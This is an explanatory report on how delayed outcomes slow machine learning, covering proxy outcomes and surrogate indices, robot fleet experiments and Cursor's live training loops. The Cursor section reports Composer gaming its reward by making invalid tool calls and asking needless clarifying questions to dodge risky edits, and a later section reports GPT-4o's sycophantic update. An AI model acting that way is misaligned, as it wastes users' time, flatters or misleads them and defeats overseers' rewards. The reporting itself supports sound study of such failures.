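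With more copies, a learner can therefore estimate the value of a slow strategy before most of its outcomes arrive, as long as a few arrive early and the delays follow the assumed pattern. If no success can arrive before day 60, the learner has to wait until then, however many copies it has, unless it finds an earlier signal that predicts the outcome.

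## Using early signals in place of late outcomes

The subscription business could check whether a customer uses the service in the week after a complaint, instead of waiting 90 days to see whether the customer stays. If that early signal predicts who stays, the business can judge a reply after seven days, which extra copies would not allow. With a day for training and release, the cycle falls from 91 days to eight, which gives about 45 rounds of feedback a year instead of four.

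An early signal used in place of a late outcome is a proxy, which medical researchers call a surrogate. Its usefulness depends on how well it predicts that outcome, including for replies that nobody has tried before.

### How much one early signal reveals

Suppose the business has tried many kinds of reply in the past. The share of customers each kind keeps typically differs from the average by five percentage points, and its correlation with first-week usage is 0.8. Usage therefore explains 64% of the variance in that share (0.8 squared). The typical error in predicting the share is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variance, so using the signal reduces the error only to 60% of its original size, from five points to three.

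The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when the business estimates what share of customers a new kind of reply will keep. It assumes as much variation among customers as there would be if about 80% stayed.

| Trials of the new reply | Error after a week, using the proxy | Error after 90 days, using outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
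| 1 million | 3.0 | 0.04 |

With 100 trials, the proxy is almost as good as the outcome. Beyond 10,000, more trials hardly improve the early estimate, because the remaining three-point error comes from whatever makes this reply better or worse than its first week suggests, and that is the same in every trial. The estimate is still good enough to rule out a reply that looks ten points worse than the rest, so the business could use the proxy to eliminate replies early and the 90-day outcomes to choose among those left.

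### Updating a forecast as each day's results arrive

A learner can also use every intermediate result as it comes in. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this developed at the audio company Spotify, which wants to recommend podcasts that people keep listening to. The reward for a successful recommendation is the number of days the user listens to the show in the 60 days after discovering it. A new show has no complete rewards for two months, but each day adds some data about everyone who has tried it.

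The method describes each show by its average listening pattern, which is the share of its listeners who play it on each of the 60 days. Records of earlier shows provide a prior, the model's starting estimate of which patterns are common and how listening on one day relates to listening on another. After ten days of results, the model updates its estimates for all 60 days. If unusually many people are still listening on day ten, its forecast for day 40 goes up. The model also estimates how uncertain each forecast is.

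The system draws one plausible pattern at random for each show, adds up the 60 days and recommends the show with the highest total. Shows with uncertain forecasts therefore keep getting some trials. An earlier paper also called *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) notes that such a system can gain information by making more recommendations or by letting time pass.

Forecasts for 200 shows that the model had not seen were fairly accurate after ten days, and more accurate with 1,000 listeners per show than with ten. More copies can therefore make early signals more informative by averaging out differences between users.

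Zhang and her co-authors call their measure of this information the value of progressive feedback. It is the reduction in uncertainty about a show's average reward that comes from adding unfinished trials to the completed ones. They prove that the expected regret on any day is at most

e^(−value of progressive feedback) × the limit for a learner that waits for complete rewards

plus a small rounding term. For one early signal with a correlation of 0.8 and a very large number of listeners, the value is about 0.51 before any complete rewards arrive. The limit on regret is then 60% of what it would be without the signal.

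If the early results reveal nothing, the limit on average regret over T days is

(60/T) · s√(2 ln n) + 3σ√(2n ln n / (Tm))

Here n is the number of shows, s is how much their average rewards typically differ, σ is how much rewards vary between listeners to the same show, and m is the number of recommendations a day. More recommendations shrink the second term but not the first, which is the loss from choosing without feedback for 60 days. A perfect early signal removes the first term.

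The researchers compared several learners in simulations that drew on 8.77 million real listening records. The learners chose among 200 shows:

- A learner that waited for complete rewards had high regret until day 60 and then improved.
- A learner that used only whether people came back the next day did about as well until day 60, but never recovered afterwards.
- The learner that updated its forecasts daily had much less regret in the first 60 days. It did only slightly worse than an imaginary learner that saw all 60 days of listening at once.

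In another simulation, 60 shows were available at a time and a new one replaced the oldest every day, so each show disappeared at about the time its first complete rewards arrived. Over 340 days, the learner with daily forecasts had less than half the regret of either alternative. But the method relies heavily on past data. When the researchers replaced the prior with an uninformative one, regret was about as high as for the learner that waited.

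Spotify then tried the forecasts on its live service, in a two-month randomised test with hundreds of millions of users. Its existing system learned only from complete 60-day records, so it gave every new show the same default forecast. With the new forecasts, each appearance of a recently released show on a user's screen was nearly 30% more likely to lead to a discovery, and 60-day listening per appearance rose by over 50%. Across all shows, days of listening per appearance rose by 7%, although there were slightly fewer discoveries. The live system always ranked shows by their best forecast and did not deliberately explore, so the test supports the forecasting model more directly than the full learning method.

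### Combining signals into an index

Early signals may conflict. For example, a job-training programme may raise employment quickly but have little effect on earnings. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine such signals into a single prediction of the long-term outcome. They fit the prediction to older data that contains both early and late results, then apply it to everyone in a new experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for treated and untreated people. The older data doesn't need to include the new treatment.

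Athey and her co-authors tested the index on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, 5,445 people had taken part in a randomised trial with nine years of follow-up. They set aside Riverside's later results and fitted the index to 13,725 people in three other places. The programme actually raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

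| Early results used | Average effect so far | Forecast from the index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 9 months | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 6 years | 8.5 | 6.4 |

A common shortcut is to use the effect so far as the forecast, which people in industry call an "autosurrogate", according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026). Here that forecast was far too high for years because the programme's effect faded. The index came within 0.3 points of the true effect after 18 months, seven and a half years early. But after three months the index was more than five points too low, with a standard error of only 0.3 points. A larger trial would have reduced the standard error without correcting the forecast.

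Training a policy on an index can also work better than training it on the early signals the index combines. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index gave almost the same estimates after the first month as 18 months of actual revenue. A policy trained directly on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing policy.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compares Netflix decisions based on two weeks of data with those based on two months. If two-month tests would approve 100 changes, the surrogate index, using two weeks of data, would approve 65 of them, plus about 17 that the longer tests wouldn't support. Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to get the same gains. An operator with spare AI copies could run the extra tests, but they would also produce more mistaken approvals.

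### Judging a trial before it ends

A value function makes this kind of prediction at any point in a trial. It estimates the final reward from the current state, assuming the system keeps following a given policy. The critic described earlier is a learned value function. Suppose it estimates a customer's chance of staying at 80% when the complaint arrives and at 86% a week after the reply, because the customer has started using the service again. The learner can use that six-point rise to update the policy without waiting for day 90.

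Spotify's ranking score combines predictions in a similar way, multiplying the chance that a user will try a show by the expected number of days they will listen if they do. A show that 10% of users try and then listen to on five days scores 0.5. One that 4% try and then listen to on 20 days scores 0.8 and ranks higher.

Many copies help keep a value function up to date because they serve customers at every stage at once. Suppose the business kept 95% of customers in their first 30 days after a complaint, 93% of those in their second 30 days, and 92% of those in their third, all over the past 30 days. Multiplying these figures gives a 90-day retention rate of 81% from only 30 days of data. Demographers estimate life expectancy in much the same way, from one year's death rates at every age.

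No customer who received a new kind of reply has reached the later stages yet. The learner has to assume that, from day 30 on, these customers will behave like earlier customers in the same state. That assumption fails if the reply changes something the state doesn't record, such as whether the customer expects another discount.

### Why more copies can strengthen a wrong conclusion

More trials reduce a proxy's random error but not its systematic error. Suppose 80% of customers use the service in the week after an apology and 82% do so after a discount, but 90-day retention is three percentage points lower with the discount. With 100 trials of each, a learner that relies on first-week usage wrongly chooses the discount 64% of the time. With 1,000 trials of each, it does so 87% of the time, and with 10,000, almost always.

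Athey and her co-authors calculate how large such errors could be in the job-training trial. Their index assumes that the programme affects later employment only through the early results. Without that assumption, 18 months of results are consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in long-term employment to a 12.4-point rise. The range is wide because the early results don't show whether the programme affects later employment in other ways, and a larger trial wouldn't show this either. For an outcome with no upper or lower limit, such as profit, early results alone would be consistent with an effect of any size.

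### How a treatment can improve a proxy and worsen the outcome

The usual test of a proxy comes from the statistician Ross Prentice. Once the proxy's value is known, knowing which treatment a person received should reveal nothing more about that person's outcome. A proxy can fail this test in two ways:

- The treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy. A discount may keep customers active this week but teach them to threaten to cancel.
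- Something unmeasured may affect both the proxy and the outcome. Keen customers use the service more and also stay longer, but a reply that gets other customers to use it more doesn't make them keen.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that an unmeasured influence can make a surrogate index overestimate long-term effects. Engagement may even rise while retention falls. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a proxy that generally goes with better outcomes, but makes the outcome itself worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that a strong correlation between proxy and outcome does not rule out the paradox. Proof that improving the proxy helps on average does not rule it out either.

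*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together prevent the paradox. People with higher proxy values must have better outcomes, whether or not they receive the treatment. The treatment must make high values more common across the whole range, not just raise the average. Finally, among people with the same proxy value, those who received the treatment must do at least as well as those who didn't. Checking this last condition directly requires late outcomes for the treatment itself.

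A plausible proxy can fail badly, as it did in a trial of heart drugs. People with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and some drugs suppress those heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also prevent deaths. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after one of the drugs had suppressed their irregular heartbeats, so every patient had already improved on the proxy. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the drugs encainide and flecainide multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5, with 56 of 730 patients on them dying during an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo.

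Earlier records of more than 3,000 patients on these two drugs had shown no sign of this danger, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990). The trial revealed the danger with far fewer patients because it had a randomised placebo group.

A follow-up trial tested a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later account of both studies, reports that the follow-up ended early because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug, and a long-term benefit looked unlikely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended the first trial's results to people with heart conditions it did not study.

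### Checking the proxy against late outcomes

The business therefore still needs 90-day outcomes to check its proxy. One check is whether the kind of reply still helps predict who stays once the proxy is taken into account. When Athey and her co-authors ran this test in Riverside, the programme still had a clear effect after they accounted for the first nine months of results, but almost none after they accounted for the first 18 months.

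A second check failed because, even with 18 months of early results, long-term employment in Riverside differed by about one percentage point from that of similar people in the other three places. The index still gave a good estimate of the programme's effect, but the link it relied on between early and late results was not exactly the same everywhere.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) explains that this second check assumes early and late outcomes are related in the same way in the new experiment as in the data used to fit the index. In a learning loop, the updates can break that relationship. Each update favours whatever raises the proxy, including actions that do nothing for the outcome, and a policy may learn to game its reward, as happened in one coding product. Athey and her co-authors suggest building a library of indices that have worked across many similar studies, but it would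 help less once a policy starts producing replies unlike any in those studies.

The time saved therefore depends on how often the proxy needs checking. Suppose the business updates its policy every eight days using the proxy, but stops after a set number of updates and waits 91 days for a full check.

| Updates between checks | Updates a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 14 |
| 20 | 29 |
| 100 | 41 |

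The proxy saves no time if every update needs a full check. If the proxy stays reliable for 20 updates, the business learns about seven times as fast as it would from 90-day outcomes alone.

The business could also keep updating while it waits. But by the time one policy's 90-day outcomes arrived, the business would have released about 11 more policies that built on it, and might have to undo them all if that policy failed its check. If the business kept some customers on an older policy that had already passed a check, it could compare newer policies with that one and return to it if they failed.

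Another option is to give less weight to a doubtful proxy. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the weight that works best in the worst case consistent with the data. No patient can both receive and not receive a treatment, so even a randomised trial can't show how the treatment's effects on the proxy and the outcome are related within one person. If the data can't rule out that the two effects point in opposite directions, the method moves the weight towards zero. This protects against misleading proxies but loses some accuracy when the proxy is good.

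More copies can broaden each check by testing more kinds of reply. To find out how well first-week usage predicts retention across different kinds of reply, the business needs to test many kinds, not just many customers. If it measures ten kinds precisely and finds a correlation of 0.8, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.95. With 200 kinds, the range narrows to between 0.74 and 0.84. Ten thousand copies could test all 200 in the same 90 days, but if a later policy produces a new kind of reply, the business would need a new check and another 90 days.

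## What experiments with robot fleets measured

Robots provide the most direct test of how much extra copies shorten learning, because nobody can speed up a physical episode and researchers can choose how many robots take part. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (Gu, Holly and colleagues, 2016) describes two robot arms that learned to open a door from shared experience. The researchers expected that collecting data two or three times as fast might speed up learning by the same factor, as long as data collection was the bottleneck. *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search* (Yahya, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes four robots trained on doors that differed in position and appearance. Robots normally stood idle while the shared policy trained, which could take hours, but the team let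 these robots keep practising. The four robots learned faster than a single robot, and their policy worked better in unfamiliar conditions.

Three studies from 2026 used larger fleets and more capable starting policies. The robot maker AgiBot took part in all three and supplied the two-armed robots, so the studies are not independent. Each study began with a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. People had already taught these models the tasks by demonstration. The experiments therefore measured how fast a fleet improves a policy that sometimes works, not how fast it learns a task from scratch.

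### One, two and four robots

*SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which robots send finished episodes to a central learner and receive new weights while they work. The learner publishes weights every 25 training steps, which reach the robots within seconds or tens of seconds. Each robot installs them between episodes. When a robot is about to fail, a person can take over, and the learner then trains on that person's corrections.

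To test the effect of fleet size, the team had one, two or four robots practise restocking grocery shelves and coolers for three hours. They recorded how long the policy took to reach an 80% success rate.

| Robots | Minutes to 80% success | Speed-up | Total robot-minutes used | Success after three hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.6 | 1 | 174 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 126.5 | 1.4 | 253 | 88.7% |
| 4 | 71.7 | 2.4 | 287 | 92.5% |

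Four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one, although Pan and colleagues call this speed-up approximately linear. A linear speed-up would have brought them to 80% in 43 minutes instead of 72. The four robots also used 65% more total robot time than the single robot to reach the same level. Large batches involve the same trade-off between finishing sooner and using more resources in total.

Going from one robot to two made learning 1.4 times as fast, and going from two to four made it 1.8 times as fast. If a fixed part of the process were limiting the fleet, as in Amdahl's law, the second doubling should have helped less than the first. The difference may be chance, since the team reports only one time for each fleet size, with no margin of error. Three times are too few to show how much an eighth or sixteenth robot would add, and the paper doesn't establish whether much larger fleets would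 keep improving at this rate. The larger fleets may also have received more human corrections, which would explain part of the speed-up.

In another experiment, the team compared practice with more demonstrations. They started with a policy that had been trained on half of their usual data and succeeded about 57% of the time. Another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised that to 61%, while three hours of practice raised it to 80%. The demonstrators could not know in advance which mistakes the policy would make, but practice revealed those mistakes, and people could then correct them. This is a form of serial dependence, because the most useful next lesson depended on what the current policy got wrong.

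### Sixteen robots on longer tasks

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on eight tasks with 16 robots. Four robots restocked groceries. The other twelve were split evenly among four longer tasks: making tea, making fruit juice, making cocktails and packing shoes into a box. These took three to five minutes and had five to eight steps, but the learner received a reward only if the whole episode succeeded. Practice lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of experience.

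| Training | Average score, all tasks | Average score, long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 76% | 68% |
| Adding recorded attempts, before live practice | 88% | 79% |
| Adding four hours of live practice | 95% | 91% |

Much of the improvement came before the fleet started practising, from about 650 hours of recordings that included failures as well as demonstrations. Live practice helped most on the long tasks, where it added 12 points. On the grocery tasks, the policy already scored 97% before practice, so it had little room to improve.

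Evaluators scored the long tasks by giving each step full, half or no credit and averaging the results, so the scores are not completion rates. If a robot had an independent 9% chance of failing each step of a six-step task, it would complete all six in only 57% of attempts.

The learner sent out a new policy every 50 training steps. In an eight-hour run, a finished episode typically took 41 seconds to reach the learner, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot. Episodes on long tasks lasted three to five minutes, so one round took at least about four to six minutes, not counting training time. Roughly 40 to 55 such rounds could fit in sequence into four hours, though the improvement may have needed fewer.

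One of Wang and colleagues' comparison methods, RECAP, had only two rounds. The robots practised for about 60 robot-hours with the starting policy, then for about another 60 with a policy trained on the results. RECAP scored 77% on the long tasks, despite using twice as much new robot experience as the continually updated policy. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of rounds, because the two methods learn differently and RECAP did not use the older recordings of failures. Pan and colleagues came closer to isolating it by running RECAP both in two rounds and with continual updates, and the continually updated version did substantially better.

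How the learner judged situations also affected how much it gained from practice. A common approach gives each situation a single value, which can hide a rare success among many failures. Wang and colleagues instead estimated the whole range of values that past actions had achieved, and trained towards the upper part of that range. With the single value, live practice raised the long-task score from 72% to 78%. With the full range, it raised the score from 79% to 91%, twice the gain from the same number of robots in the same time. The team did not vary the fleet size, so their results do not show how many extra robots would have made up for the weaker method.

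### From two robots to 96

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, tested an approach called Collective Experience Learning on fleets of up to 96 robots. People first trained a policy through demonstrations and corrections. After that, they only marked each episode as a success or failure and reset the scene, while the learner imitated the robots' own successful movements.

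The learner took up to three seconds of observations from just before a failure, searched all the robots' successful episodes for similar moments, and trained on those moments more often. If one robot dropped a lid, for example, the learner could train more often on moments when other robots had placed it successfully.

Within each task, every robot practised for the same length of time, whatever the size of the fleet. A run took seven to eight hours. The researchers then tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had not practised. The table shows the success rates in percent.

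| Task | Before practice | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3 | – | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | – | – | – |
| Folding clothes | 85.8 | – | 83.3 | 94.2 | 98.3 | – | – | – |
| Charging a phone | 60.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | – | – | – |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7 | – | – | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 | – | – |
| Packaging a phone | 79.2 | – | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

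In all five tasks, the smallest fleet's policy ended up worse than the one it started with, although for flowers the drop was only two trials in 120. With eight robots, performance on stool assembly and phone packaging was still below its starting level. The researchers suggest that a small fleet's successes covered too few of the situations in which the policy failed. A fleet can therefore be too small to make any progress in a day on a task where a larger fleet would improve.

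On phone packaging, the policy failed 16 of its 120 tests with 16 robots, nine with 32, six with 64 and two with 96. Chance in the tests could explain the difference between 64 and 96 robots, but not the one between 16 and 96. Repeating the training could also give different results.

Each robot practiced for the same amount of time, so 96 robots got six times as much total practice as 16. This is the right comparison for an operator who wants to know what extra robots add in one day, but it does not show whether 16 robots would ever catch up, or how long that would take. A larger fleet also has more variety, since robots of the same model differ slightly in hardware and calibration. Running 16 robots for six times as long would help separate the value of variety from that of more data.

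Results from the earlier stage, in which people corrected the robots, suggest that varied experience matters a great deal. Training with one robot cut the success rate from 63% to 2% at stool assembly and from 16% to 1% at phone charging, possibly because the policy adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. With four robots, the success rate rose to 80% at stool assembly and 59% at phone charging.

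However, adding more robots at that stage did not always help. Stool assembly stayed at 80% with eight robots and fell to 63% with 16, possibly because people could not supervise so many at once. Learning from the robots' own successes removed the need for human corrections, but operators still had to label outcomes and reset scenes in the 96-robot run, which produced 9,834 episodes in a day.

The learning method mattered here too. With 16 robots, phone packaging reached 86.7% when failures guided the choice of examples, but fell to 64.2%, well below the starting policy, when the learner sampled successful episodes evenly. This 22.5-point difference is almost twice the gain from expanding the fleet from 16 robots to 96.

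### How often to send out a new policy

The researchers also varied how often the robots received a new policy, using 16 robots on phone packaging. The success rate was 75.0% with a new policy every 100 training steps, 86.7% with one every 500 steps, and 80.0% with one every 1,500 steps. The starting policy had scored 79.2%, so only the 500-step interval clearly improved on it.

The data goes stale if the interval is long, but the researchers suggest that the robots may gather too little experience with each version if it is very short. The settings file gives a learning-rate schedule of 10,000 steps. If a run used all of them in seven and a half hours, the middle setting of 500 steps would take roughly 22 minutes, and the shortest, 100 steps, about four and a half. A robot finishes a packaging episode about every four minutes, so it would complete five or six episodes with each version at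 the middle setting, but only about one at the shortest.

The evidence for an ideal interval between sending out policies is limited. The gap between 500 and 1,500 steps is eight successes in 120 tests, which could easily be chance. The gap of 14 successes between 500 and 100 steps is harder to attribute to chance. The other two systems improved while sending out policies every 25 or 50 steps, but training steps are not equivalent across systems. An operator would have to find the best interval by testing.

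### What waiting for every robot would have cost

All three systems were asynchronous. Using the recorded times of every episode and pause in the 96-robot run, the researchers calculated that a synchronous schedule, in which each update required one new episode from every robot, would have collected only 33% as many episodes.

A robot typically took 4.1 minutes to finish an episode and get ready for the next. A synchronous round would have lasted 9.3 minutes, because it ended only when the robot with the longest episode or pause had finished. To find the cause of the loss, the researchers replaced unusual pauses with each robot's typical pause and repeated the calculation:

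| Recorded times used in the calculation | Episodes collected, compared with the actual run |
|---|---|
| All episodes and pauses as they happened | 33% |
| Pauses involving faults evened out | 42% |
| All pauses evened out | 78% |

Faults therefore explain only nine points of the loss. Other uneven pauses, such as the time operators took to reset a scene, explain 36 points. The remaining 22 points come from differences in how long episodes and typical pauses lasted. Faster and more regular resets could have recovered much more of the lost time than more reliable robots would have.

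The synchronous schedule would have collected about as many episodes as 32 robots working independently. In the fleet-size test, 32 robots reached 92.5% on phone packaging, while 96 robots reached 98.3%. But the replay only counted episodes and did not train a policy on them. A synchronous learner would have had fresher data, so its policy might have performed better than the loss of episodes suggests.

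Faults would take up more time if each one forced the whole system to restart. The fleet had a fault every 22 minutes on average. In the researchers' model, a five-minute restart after each fault would leave 81% of the time for practice with 96 robots but only 29% with 1,024, because a larger fleet has more faults and each one stops every robot. The actual system restarted only the affected robot, and faults took up 1.3% of robot time. That share should stay about the same in a larger fleet if robots fail at the same rate.

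### If results took two weeks

In these experiments, each outcome was known within minutes of the robot's first movement. Suppose a company instead judged phone packaging by whether the phone reached its buyer undamaged two weeks later. At the pace of the 96-robot run, the fleet would pack about 138,000 boxes with its starting policy before the first result came back.

A 10,000-step run with one refresh every 500 steps includes about 20 refreshes. If each refresh had to wait for results from the previous policy, the run would take 40 weeks instead of a working day, unless an early signal, such as whether the box had closed properly, predicted which phones would arrive undamaged.

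The experiments also did not test how fleets explore unfamiliar tasks. The tasks were fixed, and by the time the robots began learning from their own successes, their policies could already complete every task at least 60% of the time. In phone packaging, the policy completed only two of 120 attempts after demonstrations alone, and people had to correct the robots before it reached a 79% success rate. That help got the robots through the later steps of the task, which a fleet exploring alone would have had to reach unaided.

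## Language models updated from live use

The robots took minutes to finish an episode, but a language model that helps people write code can get feedback within seconds, when the programmer accepts or rejects its suggestion. Cursor has described two training loops that use these reactions, one for a model that suggests single edits and one for an agent that carries out whole tasks. Both have huge numbers of users and short feedback delays, yet each round still takes hours.

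### A model that learns when to suggest nothing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. In 2025 the model handled over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor turns the responses into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

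0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance of making more elsewhere in the code.

To avoid training on stale data, Cursor releases a new version of its model after each update and collects fresh responses before the next one. In 2025 each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

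A two-hour cycle covers about 33 million requests, so more users would probably not shorten it. Most of the remaining delay is probably in the release process, and the Tab team thought it could make the cycle much faster.

### Five hours from reaction to release

Composer is Cursor's agent for larger jobs, which reads files, edits code and runs commands. Jackson and colleagues describe its loop as of March 2026:

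1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts them into rewards.
3. The learner calculates how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version.

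The whole process takes about five hours. Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, where no user has to react. But a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and training on live use avoids the errors a simulated user would introduce.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The company gives no margins of error and does not say how many rounds of training produced these gains, so readers cannot calculate the gain per round.

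Jackson and colleagues found that rewards from live users are noisy and that the model makes progress only with large batches. They also want fresh data, because stale data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor's large user base lets it fill a large batch before the data goes stale. Beyond the critical batch size, though, more users would add little to each update.

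These figures may no longer describe the current system. By November 2026, Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software* listed Grok, xAI's model family, under the company's models.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a faulty request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1, for example, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success scores −0.6 on average, which an invalid call would avoid. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

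The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer could not lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking less attractive than editing, so the share of responses containing edits kept falling. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

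Tab's reward is also zero when the model does nothing. This works well for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But when a user asks an agent for a change and gets an unnecessary question, the user loses time, which the Composer reward did not account for.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more ways to cheat than a simulator does, but that cheating is harder to get away with. A simulator would give a cheating model a higher score, whereas users who need work done will object. This protects only against faults that users notice and react to while the training loop is still collecting their reactions.

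### Longer tasks mean fewer rounds

Most requests to Composer are short, so users respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because the user would judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

Suppose one hour of Composer's five-hour cycle is feedback delay and the other four go on training, testing and release. If those four hours stay the same, longer tasks have this effect:

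| Time until the user's verdict | Cycle time | Rounds a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 hours | about 1,750 |
| 8 hours | 12 hours | 730 |
| 1 day | 28 hours | about 310 |
| 1 week | 7.2 days | about 51 |

More users would add data to each round but would not add rounds. An agent on an eight-hour task produces one verdict in the time an agent on one-hour tasks produces eight, so Cursor would need eight times as many agents to collect verdicts at the same rate. Fewer agents might be enough, since a verdict on finished work should be less noisy.

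Cursor could keep releasing a new version every five hours while the long tasks ran. But an agent that kept its original weights for a week would finish about 34 versions behind, and Cursor would lose the fresh data it wants.

A single verdict on a long task also gives little information about which step went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly changes the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at the faulty step, such as a list of the available tools. The model with the hint acts as a teacher, and training moves the model without the hint towards the teacher's choices at that step only. Some of these mistakes show up immediately, so a learner can correct them before the task ends. But nobody knows whether the finished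 software does what the user wanted until the user has tried it.

### Testing as a delay

Every update in Cursor's loop has to pass tests before users see it. Extra copies can run independent tests at the same time, but testing still takes at least as long as the longest test, and it can't start until the new version exists.

Testing therefore gets slower as tasks get longer. To check whether a new version can still complete day-long tasks, Cursor would have to let it work for a day. In the table above, that would raise the cycle time for day-long tasks from 28 hours to 52. Cursor could test on shorter tasks instead, but might miss faults that appear only late in long tasks.

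OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a longer release process for ChatGPT. The company runs automatic evaluations and safety tests, experts talk to the model, and a small number of users try it in an A/B test. If an effect takes a month to develop, the A/B test can't reveal it sooner, however many users take part. Running more copies also doesn't shorten the experts' testing or the time needed for the final decision.

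An operator can skip tests to save time, but all the copies share the same weights, so a fault that gets through reaches every user at once.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI has explained how the update passed every numerical test.

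The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the ratings had probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

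OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. A bigger test would only have made the case for release look stronger, as happens with any misleading proxy.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

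Mass use probably helped here, since a weekend of ordinary conversations revealed what the small test had missed. Harms that develop slowly, such as the emotional over-reliance that OpenAI mentions as a concern, would take longer than a weekend to see. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

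OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. These checks should catch more faults, but most also make each round take longer.

### Passing on a lesson through the next model

Once an outcome is known, an operator can pass the lesson to other copies in several ways. The leading AI companies mostly use it to train their next model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes this training as separate from the live use of the current model. Behdin and colleagues say releases are usually a few months apart.

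Releases now sometimes follow each other much faster. The newsletter *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) links to reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. Lessons from the first model's users may not have reached the second, because a company can develop two models at the same time.

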